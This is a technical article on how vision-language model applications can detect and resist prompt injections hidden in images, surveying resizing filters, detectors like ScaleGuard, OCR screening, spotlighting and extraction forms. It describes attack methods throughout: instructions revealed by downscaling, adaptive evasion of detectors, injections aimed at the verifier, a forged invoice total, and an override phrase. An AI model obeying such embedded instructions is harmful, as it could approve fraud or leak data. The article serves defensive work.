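Generative purification did somewhat better than JPEG compression in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which reports results for eight models, including GPT-4o. A purifier called DiffPure reduced average attack success from 43.25% to 25.83%, compared with 29.39% for JPEG. That is an improvement of less than four percentage points over JPEG, and it requires the application to run an image generator on every upload. Results also varied widely between models. With DiffPure, the attack still succeeded 54% of the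 time on OpenFlamingo, an open model.

Purifying an image of a document, like applying super-resolution, can produce a plausible but wrong digit. It could also sharpen a faint hidden sentence, since readable text is normal in many images.

### Why randomness gives limited protection

A random filter prevents an attacker from knowing exactly what the model will receive, but the attack can still succeed if one image works for most of the filter's possible outputs.

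The random resizing that Yang and colleagues tested picks a size between 299 and 331 pixels, then places the image somewhere on a canvas of 331 by 331. This allows 12,529 combinations of size and position. Many differ by only a pixel or two, so an image that works for a varied sample of them will probably work for many of the rest. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise warns that when a defence relies on a huge number of random choices, an attacker can often beat it with an image that works consistently over a moderate number of those choices.

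Quiring and colleagues make a similar counting argument for their random filter, saying that an attacker would have to guess among 4 million combinations at a ratio of 5. This count is a poor measure of safety because an attacker who sets half of the available neighbours to the desired value will get that value in about half of the repaired pixels, whichever neighbours the filter picks. The filter's real strength is that changing so many pixels visibly alters the image.

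A random filter can help an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose an image gets past the filter 20% of the time. If the attacker uploads it ten times and the filter makes a new random choice each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A fixed filter always gives the same result, so uploading the same file again doesn't help. The application can reduce this risk by storing the filtered image and reusing it when the same file returns, but an attacker can change a single pixel to make the application treat the image as a new file.

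Tests on image classifiers support this scepticism. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) examined three randomised filters, including one that crops and rescales the image, and its adaptive attacks defeated all three. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that fixed versions of randomised defences were no less robust. The protection came from other effects, such as removing fine detail, which a fixed filter can also do.

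### Text and large shapes survive

Filters can remove aliasing attacks and some small pixel changes because both depend on detail that can be lost without spoiling the picture. A written instruction is made of the same kind of detail as the rest of a document. If a letter's strokes are 20 pixels wide and the median filter uses a window of 16 by 16 pixels, a pixel in the middle of a stroke has only dark neighbours, so the filter leaves it dark. Blur and JPEG compression must also preserve strokes of that size for the model to read anything on the page. A filter strong enough to remove an instruction in ordinary print would also remove the total from a receipt.

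Masked text also survives blur. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that generic filters gave little protection against instructions that models could read only after the image was greatly shrunk.

An attack on robots that uses no text shows the same limit. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested two models that turn camera images into movements, using an attack that isn't restricted to tiny pixel changes. Even after JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly degrades an image, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on one model and 100% on the other. It still succeeded at least 98% of the time when the filter reduced the number of brightness levels or added noise. Without an attack, the corresponding rates were 23% and 14%.

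### When is filtering worth the lost detail?

Anti-aliased resizing is worth using in almost any application that shrinks images. It reduced the accuracy of Lohn's classifiers only slightly, and the narrow kernels it replaces can lose thin lines and dots anyway. A selective median filter adds little once the application uses a wide kernel. The filter makes more sense when the images are photos rather than documents and the developer has to keep a known narrow kernel, for example because it is built into older software.

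Whether the other filters are worth using depends on how common attacks are and how much harm errors do. Suppose one receipt in 10,000 is an attack, and a JPEG step makes the model misread an extra 1% of harmless receipts. For every 10,000 receipts, that adds about 100 errors. If the filter lowers attack success from 49% to 45%, it prevents 0.04 successful attacks, so it is worth using only if a successful attack does at least as much harm as 2,500 misread receipts. If attack success falls from 94% to 9%, as in the MSCOCO test, the threshold is about 120 misread receipts.

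An expense tracker would probably not benefit from extra blur or compression on these assumptions. An application that only sorts holiday photos into categories might, because it needs less detail. The developer can replace the assumed 1% with a measurement by running the same few hundred receipts with and without the filter. Any filter the application keeps should run before the checks and the preview, as part of producing the canonical input.

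## Can a verifier detect manipulation by comparing several versions of an image?

A filter alters every image, even those nobody has tampered with. A verifier can instead leave the image unchanged, make copies of it at several sizes, and check whether they all show the same thing. An untampered photo of a receipt loses its small print when it shrinks from 3,000 pixels to 300, but it doesn't gain a sentence or show a different object. If a small copy contains something that the large one doesn't, that is evidence of manipulation. The strength of that evidence depends on how often harmless images show the same kind of difference.

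### Comparing a classifier's answers

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, applied this idea to image classifiers and to attacks that change many pixels slightly. They made simplified copies of each image, for example with fewer colour levels or with a median filter. Such copies often lose the attacker's changes but keep the real content. The classifier then gave each version a list of probabilities, one for each possible label, and the detector added up the differences:

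score = Σ |p(original) − p(copy)|

The score runs from 0 for identical answers to 2 for completely different ones. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless photo probabilities of 0.90 for dog, 0.07 for wolf and 0.03 for fox, and gives the simplified copy 0.86, 0.10 and 0.04. The score is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. If an attack changes the original's probabilities to 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03, but the classifier gives the simplified copy 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07, the score is 1.60.

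The detector used the highest score from several kinds of copy, because each kind removes different changes. Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only harmless images, so that at most 5% of them exceeded it. On ImageNet photos, with a threshold of 1.21, the detector found 86% of successful attacks. It also raised an alarm on 8.3% of the harmless test photos, above the 5% target. It found only 43% of the attacks made with one of the oldest and simplest methods, possibly because that method makes larger changes that survive in the copies.

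An attacker who knows about the comparison can also try to make the classifier's outputs agree across versions. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes images that a classifier mislabels in the same way with and without simplification, which keeps the score low. When Xu and colleagues tried that attack on their own detector for handwritten digits, it succeeded on 68% of images, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 30% of the brightness range. However, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger attacks readily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

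Most developers couldn't use this statistic anyway, since a provider's API usually returns text and not a probability for every possible answer.

### Comparing pixels

Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, built a detector for image-scaling attacks that doesn't need the model at all. It runs three checks and takes a majority vote:

| Check | Statistic | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the image and enlarge it again | Mean squared error between the original and the result | Above about 1,715 |
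| Replace each pixel with the darkest one in its neighbourhood | The same, or a similarity index that also compares contrast and structure | Error above about 5,683, or similarity below 0.38 |
| Convert the image to its frequency spectrum | Number of bright points near the centre | Two or more |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between matching pixels. The attacked row from the previous section has 12 pixels, three dark ones with a value of 20 and nine light ones. Shrinking the row with nearest neighbour and enlarging it again gives twelve pixels with a value of 20. Nine of them differ from the original by about 180, so the error is about 24,400. If the three dark pixels had been 200, like their neighbours, the error would have been under 2.

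The frequency spectrum shows how strongly each repeating pattern contributes to an image. A scaling attack changes pixels at regular intervals, which adds bright points to the spectrum.

Kim and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.8% with thresholds set from harmless images alone. Each check took between 3 and 174 milliseconds on an ordinary PC.

#### A less favourable retest

Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, tested these checks and several new ones. They covered seven combinations of library and resizing method, with 585 attack images for each and 585 harmless photos, and set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%. Half the test images were attacks, so guessing would have an accuracy of 50%:

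| Check | Attack replaces the whole picture | Attack changes a small area |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge, mean squared error | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Compare with a copy repaired by the selective median filter | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Compare with the repaired copy patch by patch | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Measure the spectrum where an attack would leave bright points | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Count bright points, as in *Decamouflage* | 50.0% | 50.0% |

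The small area was a black box covering 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the resized image. A hidden line of text also leaves most of a picture unchanged, so the right-hand column is probably a better guide to the Trail of Bits attack than the left.

Counting bright points did no better than guessing. Quiring and colleagues explain that harmless photos, such as one of a radiator grille, can also have several bright points. That would cause false alarms, but the method raised none in their test, so it must have missed every attack. The two studies may have counted the points differently. Calculating where the points should appear worked much better, and it requires only the image's dimensions before and after resizing.

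The studies also disagree about a statistic called the peak signal-to-noise ratio. Kim and colleagues advise against it and recommend the mean squared error. But for 8-bit images, the ratio is simply

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255) − 10 log₁₀(MSE)

so the two must separate attacks from harmless images equally well. Quiring and colleagues suspect that the earlier program produced numbers too large for its data type. In 8-bit arithmetic, for instance, 180² comes out as 144 instead of 32,400.

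An attacker can evade the spectrum checks by weakening the points that reveal manipulation or adding false ones. In one test, accuracy fell to 62% while 99% of the attacks still worked. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) reports a similar weakness in checks that compare only how often each brightness occurs, because an attacker can adjust those totals. Comparing pixel by pixel should be harder to evade, because if shrinking an image reveals a different picture, enlarging the result can't restore the original. Quiring and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of check, alongside a safe resizing method.

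Pixel comparisons can also confuse masked text with harmless texture. In the earlier example of grey letters under a checkerboard, shrinking removed a texture that added or subtracted 60 at every pixel. The mean squared error is therefore 60² = 3,600, about twice the *Decamouflage* threshold. The same checkerboard with no letters underneath also gives 3,600, so a harmless photo of coarse fabric might set off the alarm just as easily. To tell them apart, the verifier has to check what text, if any, appears in the small copy.

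### Instructions that appear only in a small copy

Zhao and colleagues studied masked text in images made by an image generator. The readable content of these images changes with their size, an effect they call scale-induced semantic shift. Their benchmark combined 30 short instructions with 10 richly textured scenes, such as a basket of coffee beans or a snow-covered forest, to make 300 images.

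An attack counted as successful if a model did not report the hidden instruction from the 512 by 512 original but did report it from a copy shrunk to 64 by 64. The researchers asked each model to describe the image and any text it saw, and Gemini 3 Pro then compared the answer with the instruction without seeing the image. The criterion depends only on models' answers, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that a person would overlook the text.

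At 64 pixels, the attack succeeded on 62.67% of images with Qwen3.5-Plus, 60.33% with GPT-4o, 57.67% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.33% with Gemini 3 Flash. The average fell steeply when the small copy was larger:

| Side of the small copy | Scaling ratio | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 1.5 | 5.60% |

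This makes the attack less alarming for applications that send images at a sensible size. According to their published rules, Anthropic and OpenAI don't shrink an ordinary photo to anything near 64 pixels. An application that shrinks images to tiny thumbnails before sending them to a model is more exposed. Even when a web-browsing agent received the images, only about 4% of runs ended in an action the attacker wanted.

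The ratio alone doesn't determine the risk, though. Anthropic accepts squares of up to 8,000 pixels per side, and the standard tier shrinks them to 1,092, a ratio of 7.3. The result has far more room for text than a 64-pixel image. The study didn't test images this large, so its low success rates at 224 and 336 pixels don't show that larger ones are safe.

#### Five filters that changed nothing

Zhao and colleagues then tested defences on a separate set of 100 images, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. A different model judged the answers and accepted partial matches, so these rates aren't comparable with the 58.75% above.

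| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area averaging | 67% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 67% |
| JPEG at quality 75, then area averaging | 69% |
| Gaussian blur | 67% |
| Random masking, with a majority vote over five copies | 68% |

None of the differences was larger than chance would explain, as expected for text hidden in an image's coarse light and dark areas.

### How ScaleGuard compares the versions

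Zeeshan and Satti had called for consistency checks across several sizes but tested none. Zhao and colleagues built one, called ScaleGuard. It works in five steps:

1. It keeps one view of the image at 512 by 512 pixels as the reference.
2. It makes nine smaller copies, or probes, at 256, 128 and 64 pixels, each with area averaging, bicubic and Lanczos resizing. Lanczos is another wide, smooth kernel, similar to bicubic.
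3. It extracts the text from all ten views.
4. It compares the text in each probe with the text in the reference. A probe votes for rejection if it contains text that the reference lacks.
5. It rejects the image if enough probes agree.

Text that disappears doesn't count, because any small copy of a document loses words. The vote also makes the detector less sensitive to a single misreading. If a row of coffee beans is misread as "COOL" in one 64-pixel probe and the other eight contain no text, the image should pass.

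The comparison needs some tolerance for small reading errors, which can cause problems with numbers. Suppose the verifier measures similarity by the share of characters that don't need to change. "TOTAL 90.00" is 91% similar to the misreading "TOTAL 9000" and 92% similar to a manipulated "TOTAL 900.00", so any threshold that accepts the misreading also accepts the manipulation. An expense tracker should therefore compare amounts exactly and send any disagreement to a person.

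ScaleGuard has two settings, the number of votes and the required similarity. The researchers chose both using three of the ten scenes, with 30 attack images and 30 matching clean ones. They allowed a false-positive rate of up to 5%, which means at most one false alarm in 30 clean images. They then tested the same settings on the other seven scenes.

#### Results before and after adaptation

ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 attack images and none of the 70 clean ones. This reduced the number of successful attacks from 43 (61.4%) to 17 (24.3%). Of the 28 rejected attack images, 26 would otherwise have succeeded and two would have failed anyway.

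The researchers next gave the attacker access to the finished detector. They found eight successful images that ScaleGuard had missed, trained the image generator on them for one short round, and tested new images on four scenes that this training hadn't used. Attack success was 42.5% without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. The detector again rejected no clean images, this time out of 40.

The attacker's training doesn't seem to have taught the generator to evade ScaleGuard. Among attacks that would otherwise have worked, ScaleGuard stopped 11 of 17 (65%) after the adaptation, compared with 26 of 43 (60%) before it. Its overall rejection rate fell from 40% to 27.5%, but fewer of the new attacks would have worked even without the detector. ScaleGuard therefore withstood this adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. The generator had only eight images to learn from, and a persistent attacker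 could train for many more rounds.

A stricter judge, which accepted only exact matches, counted far fewer successes:

| | Without ScaleGuard | With ScaleGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 11 of 70 (15.7%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| Adapted attack | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |

The improvement for the adapted attack is based on four images. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if ScaleGuard had no effect.

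#### The cost of ten views

Under Anthropic's patch rule, the reference view would use 361 tokens and the nine probes 402, for a total of 763. That is about half of what the restaurant receipt uses on the standard tier. If the verifier enlarges every probe to 512 pixels to make it easier for the model to read, the total rises to 3,610. Each view also needs its own prompt and produces its own transcript. The calls can run in parallel, but the application has to wait for the slowest one. Zhao and colleagues don't report how long the check takes.

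### How many false alarms to expect

Zero false alarms in 70 images sounds perfect, but a detector with a modest error rate could easily achieve it. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 70 independent images is (1 − p)⁷⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/70) ≈ 4.2%

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out a rate as high as about 4.2%. In an application that receives 10,000 harmless images a day, that could mean up to about 420 false alarms daily. At 30 seconds each, a person would need three and a half hours to review 420 of them.

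If one image in 10,000 is an attack, as in the previous section, and ScaleGuard catches 40% of attacks, it raises one correct alarm every two and a half days. At the upper bound, only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real, and reviewers would soon dismiss them all. Xu and colleagues set their threshold by false alarms instead of overall accuracy because most inputs in a real system are harmless.

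Even the 4.2% upper bound may be too low for a particular application. The formula assumes 70 independent images, but the clean images came from only seven scene descriptions. If all the images of a scene behaved alike, the test would amount to seven independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 35%. The scenes were also textured pictures rather than receipts, and a page of small print gives the text reader many more chances to err.

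A developer can get a better estimate of the false-alarm rate without any attack images. If the verifier processes 3,000 ordinary uploads without a false alarm, the upper bound falls to about 0.1%, or 10 false alarms a day at the same volume. The developer should choose the settings before this test and run it on images that weren't used to choose them.

### Choosing the sizes to compare

ScaleGuard's sizes suit an attack designed for 64 pixels, so an application should take its own sizes from the provider's rule. For the restaurant receipt on Claude's standard tier, that means a copy at about 1,270 by 952 pixels. If the application can fall back to a high-resolution model, it also needs a copy at about 2,212 by 1,659. For an application that makes a canonical input, the most important probe is the canonical file.

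The exact size matters most for aliasing attacks, which can fail at any other size, as Lohn's did. The kernel matters too, because a probe made with a wide kernel is unlikely to reveal aliasing. If the provider's kernel is unknown, the verifier should add probes made with nearest neighbour and with bilinear resizing without anti-aliasing. Google doesn't publish Gemini's pixel dimensions, so the developer can only try a range of sizes and could miss an aliasing attack that works only at a size between them.

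The reference view is harder to produce for large uploads. The verifier needs to read the receipt photo at full size, but a model on the standard tier would shrink it. Cutting the photo into twelve tiles of 1,008 by 1,008 pixels avoids this but uses 15,552 tokens, about ten times as many as reading the shrunken photo. Running OCR software on the developer's own machine is much cheaper. Limiting upload dimensions also helps, because smaller uploads need fewer tiles.

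### When the verifier is itself a model

A verifier that uses the same model as the application tends to make the same mistakes. If tiny pixel changes make the model misread a total, and those changes survive in every version of the image, all the transcripts may contain the same wrong number.

Using a different reader creates the opposite risk, that the main model can read text the verifier can't. DeepKeep's skewed text, for example, defeated OCR software but not the model. The resolution test by Zhao and colleagues also suggests large differences between models. At 128 pixels, the attack succeeded on 30.7% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but on 7.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini may have read more of the instructions at full size, which would also lower the attack's success rate. Still, a Gemini-based verifier could miss some text that a Claude-based application would read. Running two different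 readers and rejecting an image if either finds new text would reduce this risk but produce more false alarms.

The verifier also reads whatever the attacker wrote, so the text can target the verifier too. A hidden line could tell it to report that the image contains no text, and the probes would then appear to match the reference. The developer can limit this in several ways:

- Give the verifier no tools and no access to the user's data.
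- Send each view in a separate call, so that text in one copy can't affect how the model reads another.
- Ask only for a transcript, and let ordinary code compare the transcripts and count the votes.
- Reject the image if a transcript is missing or in the wrong format.

These measures don't stop an injected verifier from returning a plausible but incomplete transcript. Traditional OCR software is safer in this respect because it doesn't follow instructions, although it may read difficult text less accurately.

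### Why agreement doesn't show that an image is safe

ScaleGuard missed 17 of the 43 working attacks in its first test, so an image that passes may still contain the kind of message the tool is meant to detect. It also compares only text, so it would pass a wordless image that shows a sheep in one version and a wolf in another. Catching that change would require comparing pixels.

A check that counts only new text can't detect missing content, such as a decimal point that disappears from a receipt. A check that also counts missing text would reject many ordinary documents because their small print becomes unreadable in the probes. Comparing copies made after the provider's resizing doesn't help if the resizing has already made two different originals identical.

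An attacker can also avoid disagreement between the versions by writing the instruction in letters large enough to read at every size. For example, a line at the bottom of an invoice telling the model to approve the payment appears in both the reference view and the probes, so ScaleGuard finds no new text and accepts the invoice.

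## How should an application treat text that it finds inside an image?

Comparing versions of an image can't catch an instruction that is legible at every size, so the application also has to limit the effect of any text in the image. It can screen the text before the model reads the image, tell the model to treat the text as data, or withhold the image from any model that can take actions.

### Why moderation filters miss instructions

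Many applications already run uploads through a moderation model, which typically sorts pictures into categories such as violence, nudity and hate symbols. A scanned invoice with one extra sentence fits none of these categories, and a model trained on harmful pictures is unlikely to have been trained to flag that sentence.

Filters for harmful text have a similar gap. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is ordinary when it comes from the user but an attack when it appears in a stranger's document. A filter can tell the two apart only if it considers where the text came from. A filter on the user's typed message doesn't help either because, as Reddy points out, it never runs on the image.

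### Screening the text with OCR

The application can extract text from the canonical input with OCR software or a small vision model and pass it to an injection detector, which is usually a classifier trained on harmless prompts and known injections.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) describes a defense for cameras in wearable devices. EasyOCR finds the text in the picture, and a small language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction. The software masks the suspicious pieces, using a threshold of 0.7, and sends the rest of the picture to the main model. The paper warns that overly aggressive masking can remove useful information.

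Malicious instructions are harder to detect in invoices, because invoices are full of ordinary instructions to people. "Please pay within 30 days" is harmless, but "Please use our new bank account" may be a real notice or a fraud. A detector that flags every request would stop most invoices, while one that flags only phrases like "ignore your previous instructions" would miss a fraudulent change of bank account. Holding a suspicious invoice for review is probably safer than masking part of it, because a mask could cover the real total and leave a false one visible.

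According to *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), more visible text makes an injection more reliable but also easier to detect. This trade-off for attackers helps OCR screening, but only if the OCR software can read whatever the main model can.

### Where OCR and the model disagree

OCR software typically finds the lines of text first and then recognises the characters in each line, so it never tries to read a slanted or decorated line that it failed to find. A vision-language model takes in the whole image as patches and can use the surrounding words to guess at unclear letters. These models generally read well. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), most of the models tested returned instructions overlaid on a picture over 80% of the time.

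Researchers at Cisco, a maker of network and security products, measured how the appearance of text affects attacks. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, took 1,000 harmful prompts and wrote each one in black on a white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They told four models to follow the instructions in the image, with the provider's guardrails switched off for the three commercial models. The models complied with the harmful request in these percentages of cases:

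| Appearance of the text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels high | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 20 pixels, rotated by 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| 20 pixels, rotated by 90° | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |
| 20 pixels, heavily blurred | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
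| Typed text instead of an image | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

The paper's two sets of results for plain 20-pixel text differ by up to 4.8 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The larger differences suggest that most models begin to read text reliably at 8 to 10 pixels. Rotation roughly halved the success rate on every model except GPT-4o. At least one model still complied at every size and distortion tested. Almost a quarter of the attacks worked on Qwen3-VL even with 6-pixel text, which many OCR programs would struggle to read.

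These numbers depend on both how well a model reads the text and whether it refuses the request. GPT-4o's rates may be low because it read harmful requests and declined them, not because it read the text badly. The user had also told the model to obey the image, which the user of an expense tracker wouldn't do.

#### Making unreadable text readable to the model

In a follow-up experiment, Cisco selected 50 prompts that worked as typed text on GPT-4o and Claude but failed on both as degraded images. It then changed the images' pixels slightly to make them look more like the original text to a model. After this change, Claude complied with 14 of the 50 prompts when they were heavily blurred, and GPT-4o complied with 8 when they were rotated by 90°, both up from none.

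At 6 pixels, only one more attack succeeded on GPT-4o, but the number of images it failed to read fell from 35 to 10, while refusals rose from 10 to 28. GPT-4o had learned to refuse those requests because they were harmful. An instruction such as "Approve this invoice" isn't harmful in itself, so an application can't count on the model to refuse it after reading it.

Cisco argues that such images would get past OCR filters because the changes don't make the text clearer to people. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't include OCR software.

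A developer can narrow the gap by running OCR on the canonical input in all four orientations and at more than one size. If the software finds something that looks like text but can't read it, the application should treat that as a failed check and hold the image. This catches more attacks, but it also holds up crumpled receipts and bad photocopies.

Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest another warning signal, the distance between an image's embedding and the embedding of the text it contains. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or picture, and a shorter distance between two embeddings indicates a closer match. Across the twelve font sizes tested, attacks succeeded more often when the distance was shorter, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.93. The researchers knew what text each image contained, but a developer doesn't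 and can only compare an upload with known injections. The follow-up attack also works by reducing this distance, so the signal is better suited to deciding which images to review first than to blocking them.

### A transcript can be riskier than the picture

An application that has already run OCR could send the main model the transcript instead of the image. This removes anything hidden in the pixels, but it can make the model more likely to follow an instruction written in the image.

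In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in 191 documents and gave the documents to six models as either text or page images. Every prompt labelled the document as untrusted. One test used commands to add a marker to the answer or change its format. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 71.0% of the time when it received the original text, 41.8% with an OCR transcript and 1.1% with the page image.

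Poor reading doesn't fully explain the difference. In a related test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied out over 90% of such commands from the page images, but it carried out only 38% of the commands to add a marker and 58% of those to change the format. GPT-5-nano copied out more than half and carried out none. A likely explanation is that these models learned to follow instructions mainly from typed text.

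This doesn't make page images safe. Qwen still obeyed 78% of the time when a command in an image told it to replace its whole answer with a fixed phrase. An attacker can also try different wordings. On Qwen, commands to add a marker succeeded less often in images than in text, but the gap shrank from 37 percentage points after one attempt to 3 after eight. A developer should therefore send the transcript to the detector but keep it away from any model that can act, unless that model has other protection.

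### Telling the model that image text is data

The developer can also mark untrusted material so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Hines and colleagues call this spotlighting and describe three versions:

- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking also changes the text itself, for example by replacing every space with a "^".
- Encoding converts the whole text into another form, such as base64, which a capable model can decode.

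Whether the application marks text by delimiting, datamarking or encoding, the developer explains the marking in the prompt and instructs the model not to obey the marked text. Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 documents with a simple attack that instructed the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting halved the attack's success rate from about 60%. Datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, although GPT-4 could still do most of them.

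The models date from 2023, and all the documents were text. A developer can mark an OCR transcript in the same way, but can't put a symbol between the words in a photo without redrawing it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that the method works on images. It reports that spotlighting works mainly by breaking up an injection's tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. Images reach the model as patches, so only the warning in the prompt still applies to them.

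#### What a warning achieves with images

*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* found that telling models to ignore text in images was only partly effective. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, tested newer models with more serious attacks. They used 100 document images, each with an added instruction to make a particular tool call that the user hadn't asked for. They had optimised the instructions against each model without any defence, and then added the defences:

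| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning that image text is data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Rule against tool calls the user didn't request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| OCR transcript without suspicious text | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript between two "untrusted data" notices | 21% | 6% | 5% |

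The warning adds almost no overhead, and it prevented most of the attacks on Claude and Gemini, but it was much less effective for GPT-5.5. Removing suspicious text from the transcript had a limited effect by itself, probably because the model also received the original image and could still read the instruction there.

Putting the full transcript between two notices gave the best overall result. This seems to conflict with the finding that Qwen followed instructions in transcripts more often than instructions in images, but the two experiments used different models and attacks, and Chen and colleagues always sent the image along with the transcript. They also didn't test a full transcript without notices, so the notices may account for much of the benefit. A prepared attacker would probably succeed more often than they measured, because they didn't redesign the images for each defence.

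Other instructions in the prompt can undo a warning. Liu and colleagues kept a page the same and changed only whether the user permitted or prohibited the kind of operation commanded on it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite carried out every command when the user permitted the operation, but few of the commands in images when the user prohibited it. An application that tells the model to "process this invoice as requested" may therefore give an attacker the permission that the warning was meant to withhold.

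### Replacing the image with a form

A stricter design uses two models. An extraction model with no tools and no access to other data reads the image and fills in a form, and ordinary code checks each field. A second model, which can use tools, receives only the form. Some agent designs go further and separate all planning from untrusted data.

Suppose a cleaning company sends an invoice for €90.00, made up of €75.00 plus 20% VAT. Someone intercepts it and adds two lines. One tells the model to email the company's supplier list to an outside address. The other says "Corrected total: €900.00 (net €750.00, VAT €150.00)". The extraction model accepts the correction and returns:

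| Field | Rule | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A number from the company's own supplier list | 147 | Pass |
| Date | A real date within the past year | 14 September 2026 | Pass |
| Net amount | A positive number with two decimals | 750.00 | Pass |
| VAT | 20% of the net amount | 150.00 | Pass |
| Total | Net plus VAT, below 100,000 | 900.00 | Pass |

The instruction to send an email has no effect, because the form has no field for it and the extraction model has no email tool. But the false total passes every check, including the arithmetic check.

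The form limits how much an attacker can communicate. There are about 10 million possible totals, 365 dates and, say, 200 suppliers, and the net amount and VAT follow from the total. That gives about 730 billion combinations, or 39 bits, which is roughly as much information as five typed characters. This is too little for a useful instruction, but an attacker could still use the form to pass on a wrong price.

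A format check can't show whether a value is true. For that, the application needs information from outside the image, such as the purchase order for €90.00 or the amounts on the supplier's earlier invoices. It should take the bank account from its own records and never from the invoice. A second extraction model may not help, because the same correction could mislead it too. OCR would find both totals, and the application could then send the invoice to a person for review.

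The form protects the acting model only if its fields stay narrow. A 200-character "comments" field could carry the email instruction to that model. If people need the comments, the application can show them on screen without passing them to the model. A supplier's name carries the same risk, so the example uses a number from a list instead.

The main drawback of a form is that it loses any information it has no field for. If someone has written "already paid in cash" across the invoice, for example, the company may pay twice. The developer also has to design a form for each kind of document and pay for an extra model call. Forms don't suit an assistant that answers open questions about any picture a user uploads.

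### What happens when attackers know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and refine the attack, and ran a competition with over 500 human participants. Their tests covered both prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model.

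| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack | Relevance to text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks text by source, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% | Direct for transcripts, likely for warnings about images |
| StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 96% to 100% | Only for developers who train their own model |
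| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% | Direct once OCR has produced the text |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% | Direct once OCR has produced the text |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts another model from a simple task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | Direct for transcripts |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence | Likely, because it compares tool calls |
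| RPO, Circuit Breakers | Blocks harmful requests through a special prompt or training | 96% to 100% | Little, because they target jailbreaks |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had looked strong against a fixed set of attacks, with attack success rates as low as 1%. MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2%. However, the human participants' attacks succeeded in every scenario the researchers evaluated.

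Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as marking the trusted text, but Hines and colleagues use it to mark the untrusted text. The test by Nasr and colleagues may therefore be better evidence about simple delimiters than about datamarking or encoding.

The attack on Data Sentinel resembles the false invoice total. The attacker's text redefined the task, but the model still answered in a normal format, so a format check would not have caught the attack.

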